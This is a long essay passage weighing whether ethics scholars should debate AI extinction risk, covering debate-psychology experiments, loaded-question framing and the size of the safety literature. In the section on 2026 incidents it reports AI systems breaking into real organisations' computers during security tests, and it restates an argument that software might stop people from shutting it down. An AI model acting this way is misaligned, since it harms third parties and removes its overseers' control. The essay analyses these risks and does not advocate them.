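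The make-up of the panel made no reliable difference. In the first experiment there was a hint that a five-to-one majority helped when somebody also rebutted the denier, but the two larger experiments didn't confirm it. Even when every panellist spoke, in the third experiment, the majority had no measurable effect. About four in five participants recalled exactly how many advocates had been present, so a failure to notice the majority doesn't explain the result.

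That is awkward for the premise about signalling, because if viewers judge a claim's credibility by how a broadcaster presents it, a lone denier facing five scientists should look much less credible than one of three. The invitation may confer the credibility, as Levy would expect, so that the number of people on each side makes no difference, or viewers may have been influenced by what the denier said, regardless of format. Schmid and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because they had no group that heard the same claims outside a discussion.

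### Staying away, answering and cancelling

Two members of the team had earlier examined what happens when a denier goes unanswered. In six online experiments with 1,773 participants, five on vaccination and one on climate change, people listened to or read an interview with a denier. Some received no rebuttal, while others received an advocate's reply that gave the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, or did both. In the example from the materials, the denier demanded that the vaccine be 100% safe. An advocate could cite the vaccine's safety record or explain that the denier was asking for something no medical product could provide.

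The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. The difference between an advocate being absent and an advocate replying was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually regard as a medium-sized effect. Replying with facts worked about as well as exposing the denier's technique, and doing both was no better than doing one. The researchers found no sign that rebuttals backfired. American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines were the most open to the denier's message, and they benefited most from hearing an answer.

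A rebuttal's tone seems to matter little to how persuasive it is. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023) reports this result for rebuttals on social media. If it holds more widely, Bender and Hanna's mockery on their podcast probably didn't make their objections less persuasive.

The six experiments still give the legitimation argument some support. In five of them, the discussion usually left the audience less favourable to vaccination or climate action than before, even when an advocate took part and reduced the damage. The researchers generally advise advocates to turn up, but they therefore recommend refusing if that would lead the organisers to cancel the discussion.

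Whether the harm outweighs the benefit therefore depends on what the organisers do after someone refuses. Cancelling the debate was better than holding it with a rebuttal, and letting the denier go unanswered was worst. When Read refused to debate a climate change denier, the BBC replaced him with another defender of the science, so the denier still went on air but listeners heard an answer. A producer who couldn't find a replacement might have let the denier speak alone.

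An ethics scholar who declines to discuss extinction is unlikely to stop the discussion. By 2026 the subject had reached the public through open letters, ministers' speeches and a panel hosted by US senator Bernie Sanders. Organisers can easily find another critic, or go ahead without one. On this evidence, refusal makes most sense when it is collective, with so many respected scholars declining that organisers give up. But that would work only if organisers thought a panel without critics was not worth holding, and Sanders's panel went ahead with a title that took the threat for granted.

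The experiments also suggest that, instead of refusing, a scholar could accept a debate on condition that the moderator begins by describing the state of expert opinion, since both a warning and a reminder of the consensus helped. That description would be easy to write for climate change, but for extinction risk the two speakers would first have to agree on what to include.

### Whether the comparison holds for an open question

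Psychologists can call a drop in support for vaccination "damage" because they know that vaccines work, and they can call the impression that climate scientists are evenly split false because they know roughly how many hold each view. Nobody has comparable knowledge about extinction, so if a debate made its audience more worried about AI, a psychologist could measure the change but couldn't say whether it was for the worse.

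Xin (2026) examines this distinction in *not up for debate*, a study of universities that cancel speakers. She calls a question epistemically settled when only one side has evidence and good arguments, whatever the public believes. The shape of the Earth would still be settled even if half the country came to think it was flat. She argues that people draw the wrong conclusions from this in both directions.

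When a question is settled, refusing someone a platform avoids misleading the audience, but it may make people distrust universities, because they may suspect that academics hold their views for political reasons and won't defend them. Xin admits there is little direct evidence of this effect. She also warns that people who restate an opponent's view tend to distort it, which is a reason to argue with the opponent in person.

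There is a strong case for hearing several sides of an open question, but she sees some reason to refuse even then. A debate can stigmatise a group so badly that its members stop speaking, or that listeners stop believing them. Her main example is debate over whether trans women are women. The extinction argument fits this pattern poorly, because making it doesn't require denying anyone's identity or standing. Some ethics scholars do say that safety researchers belittle their work, and a scholar might reasonably refuse to appear with a person who had done so, but that would not be a reason to avoid the question.

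One of Levy's readers raised the hardest case for him, a speaker who disputes the evidence against the speaker's own claim. Levy replied that people don't need to reopen a question just because somebody is questioning it. He had evolution in mind, and he was right about that because biologists settled the question with argument and evidence, but no comparable body of work has settled the question of AI extinction risk.

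The argument therefore depends largely on what "speculative" means in the first premise. If it means only that nobody has proved the claim, as Häggström concedes of his own premise about AI's goals, then both sides may well have something to say, and an audience that infers this from a debate is right. If it means that there is no good reason to believe the claim, a debate might mislead people. But a critic who calls the claim speculative in this second sense has taken a position on the question itself and, like Hanna, needs to give reasons for it, as Westerstrand and colleagues did in a journal. She can't use the legitimation argument in place of reasons, because without them she has no grounds for thinking that the signal is misleading.

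### Experts who take extinction seriously

Safety researchers usually reply that the comparison with creationism insults the people on their side. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks that underlie current AI, and both warn that AI could end humanity. They don't need a debate invitation to be credible. Levy's theory supports them here, because he counts expertise as higher-order evidence. In his example, someone who disagrees with a mathematics PhD over a difficult sum should assume that the mistake is probably their own.

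The field is divided, however. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, dismisses the danger. A listener who defers to Turing Award winners will find two on one side and one on the other, which gives them a reason to hear the arguments without treating either view as settled.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

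Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object to drawing conclusions from surveys of this kind, citing an earlier one that Grace helped to run. A probability for a coin toss comes from counting many tosses, but there are no previous arrivals of human-level AI to count, so a probability for that comes from asking people what they think. They are right that the 5% isn't a measurement, and anyone who multiplies it by trillions of future lives is relying on it far too heavily. But it does show that many competent people think the danger is real, which is enough to distinguish the claim from creationism.

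A second objection is that these people are experts in the wrong thing. Westerstrand and colleagues cite the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 remark that running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on public affairs, and apply it both to the heads of AI companies and to the researchers who advise governments about existential risk. The objection has some merit, because knowing how to train a neural network is directly relevant to whether people can build much more capable machines, but much less relevant to how governments, armies and the public would respond to them. But the same doubt applies to linguists, sociologists and everybody else, since no profession has experience of human extinction. That is a better reason for experts from several fields to discuss the question together than for keeping them apart.

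The premise that a debate signals credibility still stands. Imundo's participants did not take the contrarian's expertise into account, so appearing in a debate might raise Hinton's credibility and a crank's by the same amount. But an audience would be right to take Hinton seriously, so the critic would have to show that it took him too seriously. None of the experiments described so far measures that. The audience vote at the June 2023 Munk Debate comes closer, but one evening's vote can't settle the question.

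### The incidents of 2026

Westerstrand and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI can't pose an existential risk by itself "any more than any other material object". They thought that politics, policy, economics and law were firmly in control of technology. Both claims became harder to defend in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests. Nobody had meant the systems to attack those organisations, and the systems carried out the attacks without a person directing each step.

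These incidents are relevant to whether an AI with harmful goals could act on those goals. They also show that developers can fail to contain systems they are testing, which was still a prediction in 2023. To that extent, losing control of an AI system is no longer speculative.

The claim is still about extinction. None of the systems was a superintelligence, so the incidents don't show how soon anyone could build one. They also don't show that the systems had goals of their own and put them ahead of human welfare. A system trying to do well in a security test can cause harm because its makers set the test up badly, much as a badly programmed industrial robot can. The companies could also find out afterwards what had happened, which they could not do if a superintelligence had killed their staff.

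Ethics scholars can cite the same events to support their own position. The victims were real organisations, the harm has already happened, and the companies responsible had decided how to run the tests. An ethics scholar might argue about liability and about who should be allowed to run such tests. She could do this without granting that extinction is likely, and she would have much to discuss with a safety researcher who worries about the same failures for a different reason.

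## Whether answering a question accepts its framing

An ethics scholar who is willing to share a stage with anyone may still object to the question being debated, on the grounds that any direct answer, even a dismissive one, seems to accept the asker's assumptions. The legitimation argument is about how an event looks to an audience, but this objection would apply equally to a question asked in a private email.

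### What a loaded question takes for granted

Suppose a manager asks an employee, "Have you stopped taking stationery home?" Whether the employee says yes or no, she admits that she has taken it. Linguists call the assumption behind both answers a presupposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, as opposed to the main content of what they say.

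Here the presupposition comes from the verb "stop", because nobody can stop doing something they never did. *Preconditions and Projection* (Roberts and Simons, 2023) argues that verbs like this have no built-in requirement that listeners already accept the earlier state. Listeners infer it from the verb's meaning. A speaker can therefore introduce an assumption that is new to listeners, who often accept it without comment, as they do when a stranger mentions "my sister" and they conclude that she has one. Some social psychologists have inferred from experiments that people accept even false presuppositions automatically, but some linguists now think that whether people do so depends on the expression.

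Now take the question "How likely is AGI to escape human control?" A scholar who answers "very unlikely" has disagreed with the people who fear extinction, yet she seems to have accepted that:

- AGI is a definite kind of thing, so people could tell whether someone had built it;
- somebody is going to build it;
- it will act as a single agent that could get away from its keepers;
- until then people will control it, and "people" means humanity in general, not a handful of companies;
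- anyone can sensibly put a probability on the event.

The assumption about control comes from the verb, as with "stop", since nothing can escape control unless somebody has it. The idea of an agent comes more from the image than from the grammar. The same verb can describe gas leaking from a pipe, but an AI that escapes sounds like a prisoner who planned to get out.

These assumptions are common in academic writing on the subject. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions. The papers seldom defined AGI well, and some writers assumed without argument that machines would become conscious. Many papers included numerical predictions, which the reviewers think make guesses seem objective. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any AI depends on, and the papers tended to treat AI as a stand-alone agent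 whose abilities keep growing. The sample excludes books, such as Bostrom's, and blogs, where safety researchers have made many of their arguments. The review does not settle whether the extinction argument needs these assumptions.

### Bender's refusal of the terms

Bender (2026) states the objection most fully in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, a newsletter post of 13 January answering two AI enthusiasts. Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, had argued in an essay, "The rise of AI denialism", that AI would soon be everywhere and that denying this made it harder to prepare. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, had said on a podcast that some critics dismiss AI as a scam that is going away, and so don't help work out how to limit its harms.

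Bender doesn't accept that "AI" is a thing, that it is inevitable, that it has promise, or that it will bring unlimited productivity. Rosenberg and Mollick treat anyone who rejects these premises as absent from the discussion, which she calls a weird kind of erasure. She and Hanna had joined the conversation with a whole book, which she says they wrote to reject the framing that AI "boosters" and "doomers" share and to turn attention to the harms companies cause in making and selling these systems. She replies that Rosenberg and Mollick "don't get to set the terms of debate".

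She wants a discussion about the industry's political economy and about data and labour rules strong enough to restrain it. She says plenty of people are already having it. Activists oppose giant data centres, labour organisers fight the devaluing of their members' work, and artists and journalists defend their own. She admits that money from AI's cheerleaders and some doomers buys policymakers' attention, but adds that some policymakers listen to people who don't pay.

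Mollick had also asked critics to test AI on the hardest tasks they could find before walking away from it. Bender declines because she doesn't think it is her job to test products for technology companies. As a computational linguist, she would rather explain how the systems work and why they seem compelling, so that people can make better decisions about them.

Bender is right that none of this is opting out, but her post has little to do with extinction. Three of the premises she rejects (inevitability, promise and unlimited productivity) are the enthusiasts' claims, and many safety researchers also reject at least one of them. The people who signed the 2023 pause letter can't have thought the technology was inevitable. The safety side shares only the fourth premise, that "AI" is a thing, so a reader could agree with Bender about all four and still accept most of the extinction argument.

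She says the conversation people need to have is not about whether "AI" is a thing. But she also says that undercutting its "thingness", a word she takes from the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman, is an unfortunately necessary step towards seeing the harms clearly. So she does argue with the presupposition that "AI" is a thing.

### The framing argument in premises

Put as an argument for declining the question, the case runs like this:

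1. Questions such as "How likely is AGI to escape human control?" take disputed claims for granted.
2. A critic who answers as asked reinforces those claims.
3. She can't avoid this by disputing the claims openly, or by granting them only for the sake of argument.
4. She would do more good by raising a question of her own.

The list of assumptions behind the AGI question supports the first premise, but only for that wording. The question "Could software that companies are now trying to build kill everyone?" has far fewer assumptions behind it. The second premise fits what linguists know about presupposition, but a careful critic doesn't have to answer the question as asked.

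The third premise is the weakest, and critics of AI have themselves shown why. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna address the p(doom) question that Schumer put to his guests, whose answers, they report, ranged from 0 to 90%. They call p(doom) "the wrong metric and the wrong framing", say that the estimates come from fantasy rather than data, and want people to discard the framing. They also call "AI" a marketing term that covers unrelated technologies, and suggest asking what a company is automating, such as bail decisions, speech transcription or text production.

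Bender and Hanna then give "doom" a different meaning. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on similar evidence and held her for eleven hours. The woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Bender and Hanna discuss p(doom) for several pages, but this passage makes clear that they do not accept the assumptions behind it.

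Another critic, El Louadi (2025), answered the argument on its own terms, evidently without having to believe in superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* examines two publications from that year which claimed that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both rely on the same chain of reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and El Louadi tests each step against evidence from 2023 to 2025. That evidence predates the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, so parts of it may be out of date.

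Disputing an assumption takes time and can sound evasive. A moderator who wants a number and gets a lecture on the word "intelligence" may feel that the speaker has dodged the question. In her debate with Bubeck, Bender stated her objection and then carried on, which seems about right for a live event.

Granting an assumption for argument's sake is riskier than attacking it. It can be useful, because it lets a scholar go straight to the questions she cares about, such as who would own such a machine if somebody built it, and who could order it switched off. Mathematicians often assume things in order to disprove them, and nobody thinks they believe what they assumed. A general audience may be less careful. Bareis and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the "radical foreshortening of the conditional", for the slide from "if" to "when" that Loi, Müller and Spielkamp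 also described. So the third premise has some truth when a scholar grants an assumption in public, but very little when she attacks it.

### Working to someone else's agenda

The fourth premise doesn't depend on whether an answer concedes anything. A scholar may know how to take a loaded question apart and still not want to spend her career doing it. Gebru made this point in an interview with Navaroli (2025) in *Through to Thriving*, a podcast series on technology policy. She said that a few people with a lot of money imagine the world they want and get the power to build it. Everyone else lives "in someone else's imagination" and says "don't do this, don't do that", always reacting and never getting to plan anything of their own.

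Gebru was talking about technology in general, and her best example is about cars. She recalled reading about some Princeton students who assumed that the future should have self-driving cars. Pedestrians were an obstacle, so the students proposed that everyone wear a tag that would signal to the cars, at a cost of something like $2,000 each. Someone who joined that discussion to argue for a cheaper tag would already have accepted that people must adapt to the cars. In a 2017 talk, Gebru had used seat belts to show how slowly safety measures become normal. She said she would now talk about how cars came to dominate transport.

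She could also point out that her institute's staff used the time to start writing about futures they would like. One essay, on an internet that would suit their grandparents, led to research projects, including online archives for cultures that pass on knowledge by speech and a federation of small companies that would each build language tools for a few African languages. Gebru did read the writings of people who pursue AGI, for a paper with Torres about their ideology. She said she hated having to, but that it taught her which principles they were acting on.

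This is a good reason for a person to turn down most invitations, but a weaker one for a whole field to ignore a question, because people sometimes ought to be reactive, as when a building is on fire. Whether extinction risk is like that depends on how likely extinction is, which Gebru's point about imagination can't establish.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes a related complaint about critics themselves and calls the problem "criti-hype". Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as guest, applies the term to fears of AI. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises a 2024 essay by Vinsel. Vinsel thinks that academics who say they care about suffering too often study technologies that barely exist, because those attract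 citations, book contracts and grants. He wants them to begin with the hardships people already suffer, such as unsafe housing or insecure work, and only then ask where technology comes in.

Selwyn points to education, his own field, where academics have written at length against emotion-detecting classroom software that hardly any schools use. He argues that many education companies need only the idea of such a product to attract investors, and that critics who give the idea sustained attention spread the same hype in dystopian terms.

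This applies best to critics who believe the sales pitch and add a warning. It applies less well to Bender and Hanna, who say the product doesn't do what the seller claims. Selwyn's stronger claim, that sustained attention of any kind perpetuates hype, would apply to them too, but he offers no measurements to support it. The rule is also hard to apply. Vinsel's examples of emerging technology include facial recognition, yet facial recognition led Detroit police to Williams and Woodruff. And a scholar who starts only where people are already in pain will never work to prevent harms that haven't happened yet. Selwyn allows there may be some value in watching for such harms.

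Vinsel gives another reason to concentrate on the present. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, he argues that business futurists and analysts have a bad record of forecasting what technology will do. That record is evidence about the extinction argument itself, since it equally weakens forecasts that superintelligence is near or far away.

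The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks that talk of AGI both sets the agenda and overrides other concerns. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is former Google head Eric Schmidt's response to the climate harm from AI. He said that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so the better bet is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. Someone who accepts that reasoning can't treat any harm from AI as a reason against building more of it.

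Schmidt's reasoning does stop other arguments, but it assumes that AGI will do what its owners want, and people who make the extinction argument reject that assumption. A safety researcher who debated Schmidt would attack the same promise that AI Now wants to attack.

### "AGI is undefined" is already a rebuttal

AI Now also complains that nobody agrees on what AGI is or when it will arrive, which makes claims about it hard to contest. Sixteen researchers, Margaret Mitchell among them, have worked this out in more detail. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want the field to drop AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

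- People use one word and wrongly suppose that they agree about the goal.
- Vague goals produce bad science, because no experiment could refute a claim about them.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical.
- Incentives or luck decide which goals the field pursues.
- The promise of a "general" system lets researchers put off deciding what it is for.
- Affected communities and other disciplines have little say.

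The definitions they cite differ widely. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two panellists exchanging probabilities could therefore be talking about different events. The vagueness is a problem for critics too. AI Now cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. If the word has no agreed meaning, it isn't clear what those researchers thought was unlikely.

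Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that the field should keep the goal and define it better. They say that some attempts are thoughtful and that they can't rule out a successful one. But they think that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the word carries so much cultural weight that any definition will encourage hype. If the field must have one overall goal, they would make it supporting and benefiting people.

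All this concerns what researchers should aim at, and someone who fears extinction could accept the whole recommendation. The complaint that "AGI" is vague applies more widely, to any argument that uses the term. If a safety researcher says that people will soon build AGI, and a critic replies that no observation could show whether they had, the critic has given an object-level rebuttal. A scholar who declines a debate "because AGI is undefined" has therefore made an argument, and a safety researcher can answer it by saying what he means by the term. The scholar then needs a new reason for declining.

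### The argument without the disputed words

It isn't hard to say it without the term. Häggström's version, with its machine superior in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, already avoids AGI, and the philosopher Leonard Dung, whom Bareis and colleagues quote, lists some abilities that a dangerous system would presumably need, including planning, persuasion, hacking and science. The following version uses neither "AGI" nor "intelligence", and it concerns only people who are alive when it happens:

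1. Companies are trying to build software that plans, persuades, breaks into computers and does scientific research better than any person or organisation, and that acts without a person approving each step.
2. They may succeed.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such software pursues only what its makers intend. If it pursued something else, it would usually do better by keeping people from stopping it.
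4. Software with these abilities might manage that, and might kill everyone in the process.

The conclusion is that companies which go on building it before anyone has solved the problem of aims are putting everyone's life at risk.

This version avoids several objections. Because the list names separate abilities, it doesn't matter that AGI is undefined or that nobody can rank species and machines on one scale of intelligence. The objections about machine consciousness and longtermism don't apply either.

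The restatement also gives no date. The Obsolete newsletter post *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that people on the worried side claim the nearness of AGI was never essential to their case. That is true of the premises above, but a date matters a lot to anyone deciding what to do this year. Leaving it out makes the argument easier to defend but a weaker reason for urgency.

Other objections still partly apply. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in Bareis and colleagues' sample, disputes the idea that machines will improve themselves until they are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He points to slowing hardware growth, falling research productivity and the limits of physics, and asks for extraordinary evidence. The restated argument requires only enough of an advantage to win, not such extreme self-improvement, so his objection now applies to the claim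 that companies may succeed, where it has less force. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues share Hanna's doubts about benchmarks. Those doubts also still apply, but people can now investigate them one ability at a time.

The objection to made-up probabilities also still applies to the restatement, which uses "may" and "might" in place of a number. A government that has to choose between this danger and others will want to know how likely this one is.

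Two objections still stand almost in full. The first is Bareis and colleagues' complaint about material conditions. Software runs on machines that people own, power and repair, so anyone arguing for extinction risk has to explain how the software would keep running once people tried to turn it off. The second, about testability, comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write for their own company, Mechanize, whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their objection deserves an answer. Safety researchers expect software with harmful aims to behave well until it is strong enough not to, so bad behaviour in tests confirms their fear and good behaviour doesn't count against it.

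A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the three were insisting on empirical evidence as if no other kind counted. That is partly fair, since people reason about things they can't test. Safety researchers could give a better answer by saying in advance what would reassure them, such as a method that reliably finds harmful aims that other researchers have deliberately trained into a system and hidden.

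### When the reply is about who benefits

A common reply to the extinction argument concerns the motives for making it and its effects, rather than its premises. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute Gebru founded, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. AI Now argues that such warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and lead more people to adopt the products. Marcus, an AI researcher and critic with a different position, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow the industry down but sped it up instead.

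All of them could be right about the effects even if every line of the restated argument is true. Firms that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglary, but nobody can work out the burglary rate from their profits. Declining to debate a question because it serves the companies would be principled, but it wouldn't rebut the argument.

A critic can turn a point about who benefits from a claim into an objection by tying it to one of the argument's premises. If the evidence that companies may succeed consisted mainly of forecasts by their own executives, she could say this premise rests on the word of people who gain when investors believe it. A safety researcher would then have to produce other evidence, such as independent tests.

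Even someone who accepts every premise of the extinction argument has a reason to stop telling investors and governments that AGI is nearly here, if they agree with Marcus's complaint about the argument's effects.

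## Whether a large blog literature puts an unfair burden on critics

The restated extinction argument fits on half a page, but its defenders have set out their case over two decades in books, papers, blog posts and forum threads. A critic who answers one version may be told that a better one exists elsewhere. A scholar who does not object to the wording of the question may still decline to debate it because a proper answer would take too much of her time.

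### Two burdens

That complaint treats two burdens as one. The burden of proof is the duty of whoever makes a claim to give evidence for it before others need to answer. The burden of rebuttal is the time and work a critic needs to read and answer a body of argument.

The burden of proof on someone making a claim is separate from the work critics must do to engage with it. A man who tells the street that his neighbour is a spy owes everyone some evidence, but they can understand the accusation in a moment. A mathematician who publishes a 600-page proof may have proved everything she set out to prove, but anyone looking for a mistake in it still faces months of work. So the length of a literature doesn't show whether its authors have met their burden of proof.

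If safety researchers have given too little evidence, they should find more or claim less, but if they have scattered good evidence over too many places, they should collect it. A critic who says "it's all blog posts" could be making either complaint, and sending her more links wouldn't address either one.

### Why so much of the argument is on forums

Modern work on aligning AI with human values grew out of the writing of Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025). Bostrom put the paperclip-making machine into a philosophy paper in 2003, but Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion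 to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

People in the field built their own venues. Besides LessWrong, they had the Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015. *AI Alignment Forum* records that in 2018 they replaced it with the forum of that name, which is for technical research. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that they now expected a website to allow faster and fuller review.

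People who think they have only a few years care a great deal about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they gave reasons besides haste. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. These researchers weren't thinking about outside critics, and nobody seems to have meant to overwhelm critics with text, but the effect on critics is much the same.

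An outsider who wants to join the Alignment Forum to reply there must also first gain significant trust from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Anyone can publish a reply elsewhere, but the people it answers are less likely to see it.

The size of the blog literature is hard to estimate because surveys of the field tend to count papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that it leaves out the forums, which it calls central for certain communities. Roytburg and Miller mapped 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and ethics. Both surveys cover the part of the literature that critics complain about least.

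### Who has checked it

In June 2024 Bender devoted a podcast episode, *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), to a Google DeepMind document about whether language models might intentionally deceive people. Her guest was Ali Alkhatib, a computer scientist and former director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco. In the episode's description, the podcast's makers accuse the company of using a preprint server (a site where authors post papers before peer review) to "dodge peer review". They call the document bad science and complain that it influences the public conversation anyway.

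This complaint is about the burden of proof, since Bender and Alkhatib had found time to read the document and spend an episode on it. Whether the company was dodging anything is a separate question. Machine learning researchers of every kind now post preprints, as Transformer notes, and many of them have published nothing about human extinction.

Some critics of the industry distrust peer review too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. They think that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a safety paper's acceptance at a leading computer science conference should reassure ethics scholars only a little.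 Those scholars could consistently ask for reviewers from other disciplines, but they couldn't reject a safety paper just because no such conference had accepted it.

The same issue contained the most detailed study of how the safety community produces its claims. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student club, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums,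 so that her friends, career and evidence all come from the same community.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their study as finding a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a small group with outsized influence on policy, and a danger that everyone comes to think alike. This is higher-order evidence, in the sense Levy uses when discussing invitations. It gives an outsider a reason to discount agreement among many people on a forum, because they may have learned their view from one another. It doesn't identify a false premise, and Ahmed and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that people need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, so the claims still need to be evaluated.

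When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the few commenters found them hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, which suggests that the burden of rebuttal falls on both sides.

Thorstad is a more sympathetic critic than most. He was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute when he announced his blog, Reflective Altruism, and in *Blog update* he said he liked many things about effective altruism. In the blog's *Epistemics part 1*, he grants that blogs, forums, podcasts and foundation reports are more accessible than journals, but objects that they lack most of what makes academic review work. Journal editors choose expert reviewers, hide their names and can reject a paper. On a forum, whoever turns up reviews the work after publication, usually under a name the author can see. Foundations sometimes commission reviews in advance, but they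 often tell the author who the reviewers were, and Thorstad had never heard of a foundation scrapping a report because of its reviews.

He concludes that most scholars think the bulk of this writing isn't worth their time, so they neither read it nor reply. He admits that his own blog has the same defects. His evidence that scholars think this way is thin, since he offers no survey and says only that almost any faculty member would confirm it. His evidence that peer review works is better but limited. In studies of grant proposals and economics papers, the work that reviewers rated highly went on to collect more citations. This shows that reviewers can predict what their colleagues will find useful, but not that they can tell whether a forecast about superintelligence is right.

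### What it costs to read and to answer

A critic who reads a million words of this literature at 250 words a minute needs 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. That is more than a week and a half of full-time work before she starts writing her reply.

By academic standards, 67 hours of reading isn't much. If the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller mapped averaged 8,000 words, reading them all would take about 3,400 hours, and nobody thinks the ethics and safety conferences are treating anyone unfairly. A newcomer to an academic field can read a survey and the few papers that everyone cites, trusting that reviewers have kept out some of the worst work, while a newcomer to a forum has upvotes, which measure what its members liked. An outsider's main problem is not knowing which 20,000 words are enough to read.

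Replying to a blog literature can take far more time than reading it. Thorstad says that an average blog post takes him perhaps four hours and an average paper perhaps four months. If he did nothing else in those months, the paper would take about 700 hours. A scholar who answered every four-hour post with a journal article would work more than a hundred times as long as the people she was answering, and would never catch up. She could avoid this by replying with blog posts, though her university may not count them as research.

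People who share the safety community's interests face the same difficulty. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* was written by a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI. She states the argument briefly, lists the gaps she sees, and adds that others may have filled any of them in the countless writings she hasn't read. If someone who works on the subject can't be sure what its literature contains, safety researchers can't reasonably demand that an ethics scholar master it before speaking.

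### Many arguments, loosely joined

The burden of rebuttal also depends on how the arguments fit together. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn wrote an essay on what they call undefeatable arguments for AI doom. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), recommends it for showing that having many arguments is no merit in itself. On Gyges's reading, people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument convinced them. Such a belief is hard to change by argument, because it doesn't depend on whichever argument a critic refutes.

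A long list of arguments is hard to attack. Suppose that ten independent arguments support a conclusion, that each has a 10% chance of being sound, and that any one of them would be enough. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A critic who completely refutes one of them lowers that to 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. She may have spent a month on the refutation, and could reasonably feel that this is unfair.

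A chain of premises is different, because a critic who refutes any one of them defeats the whole argument. If a conclusion needs four steps and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Häggström's three premises form a chain, so his version is fairer to critics, who can weaken it more with less work.

The 65% figure also assumes that the arguments are independent. If all ten assume that an advanced AI would pursue one fixed goal, and that assumption has only a 10% chance of being true, then together they can't contribute more than 10% to the probability of the conclusion. A critic who faces a long list should therefore look for shared assumptions before she answers individual arguments. But when the arguments really are independent, having more of them does strengthen the case. Biologists support evolution with fossils, genes and the distribution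 of species, so one fake fossil isn't a good reason to reject it.

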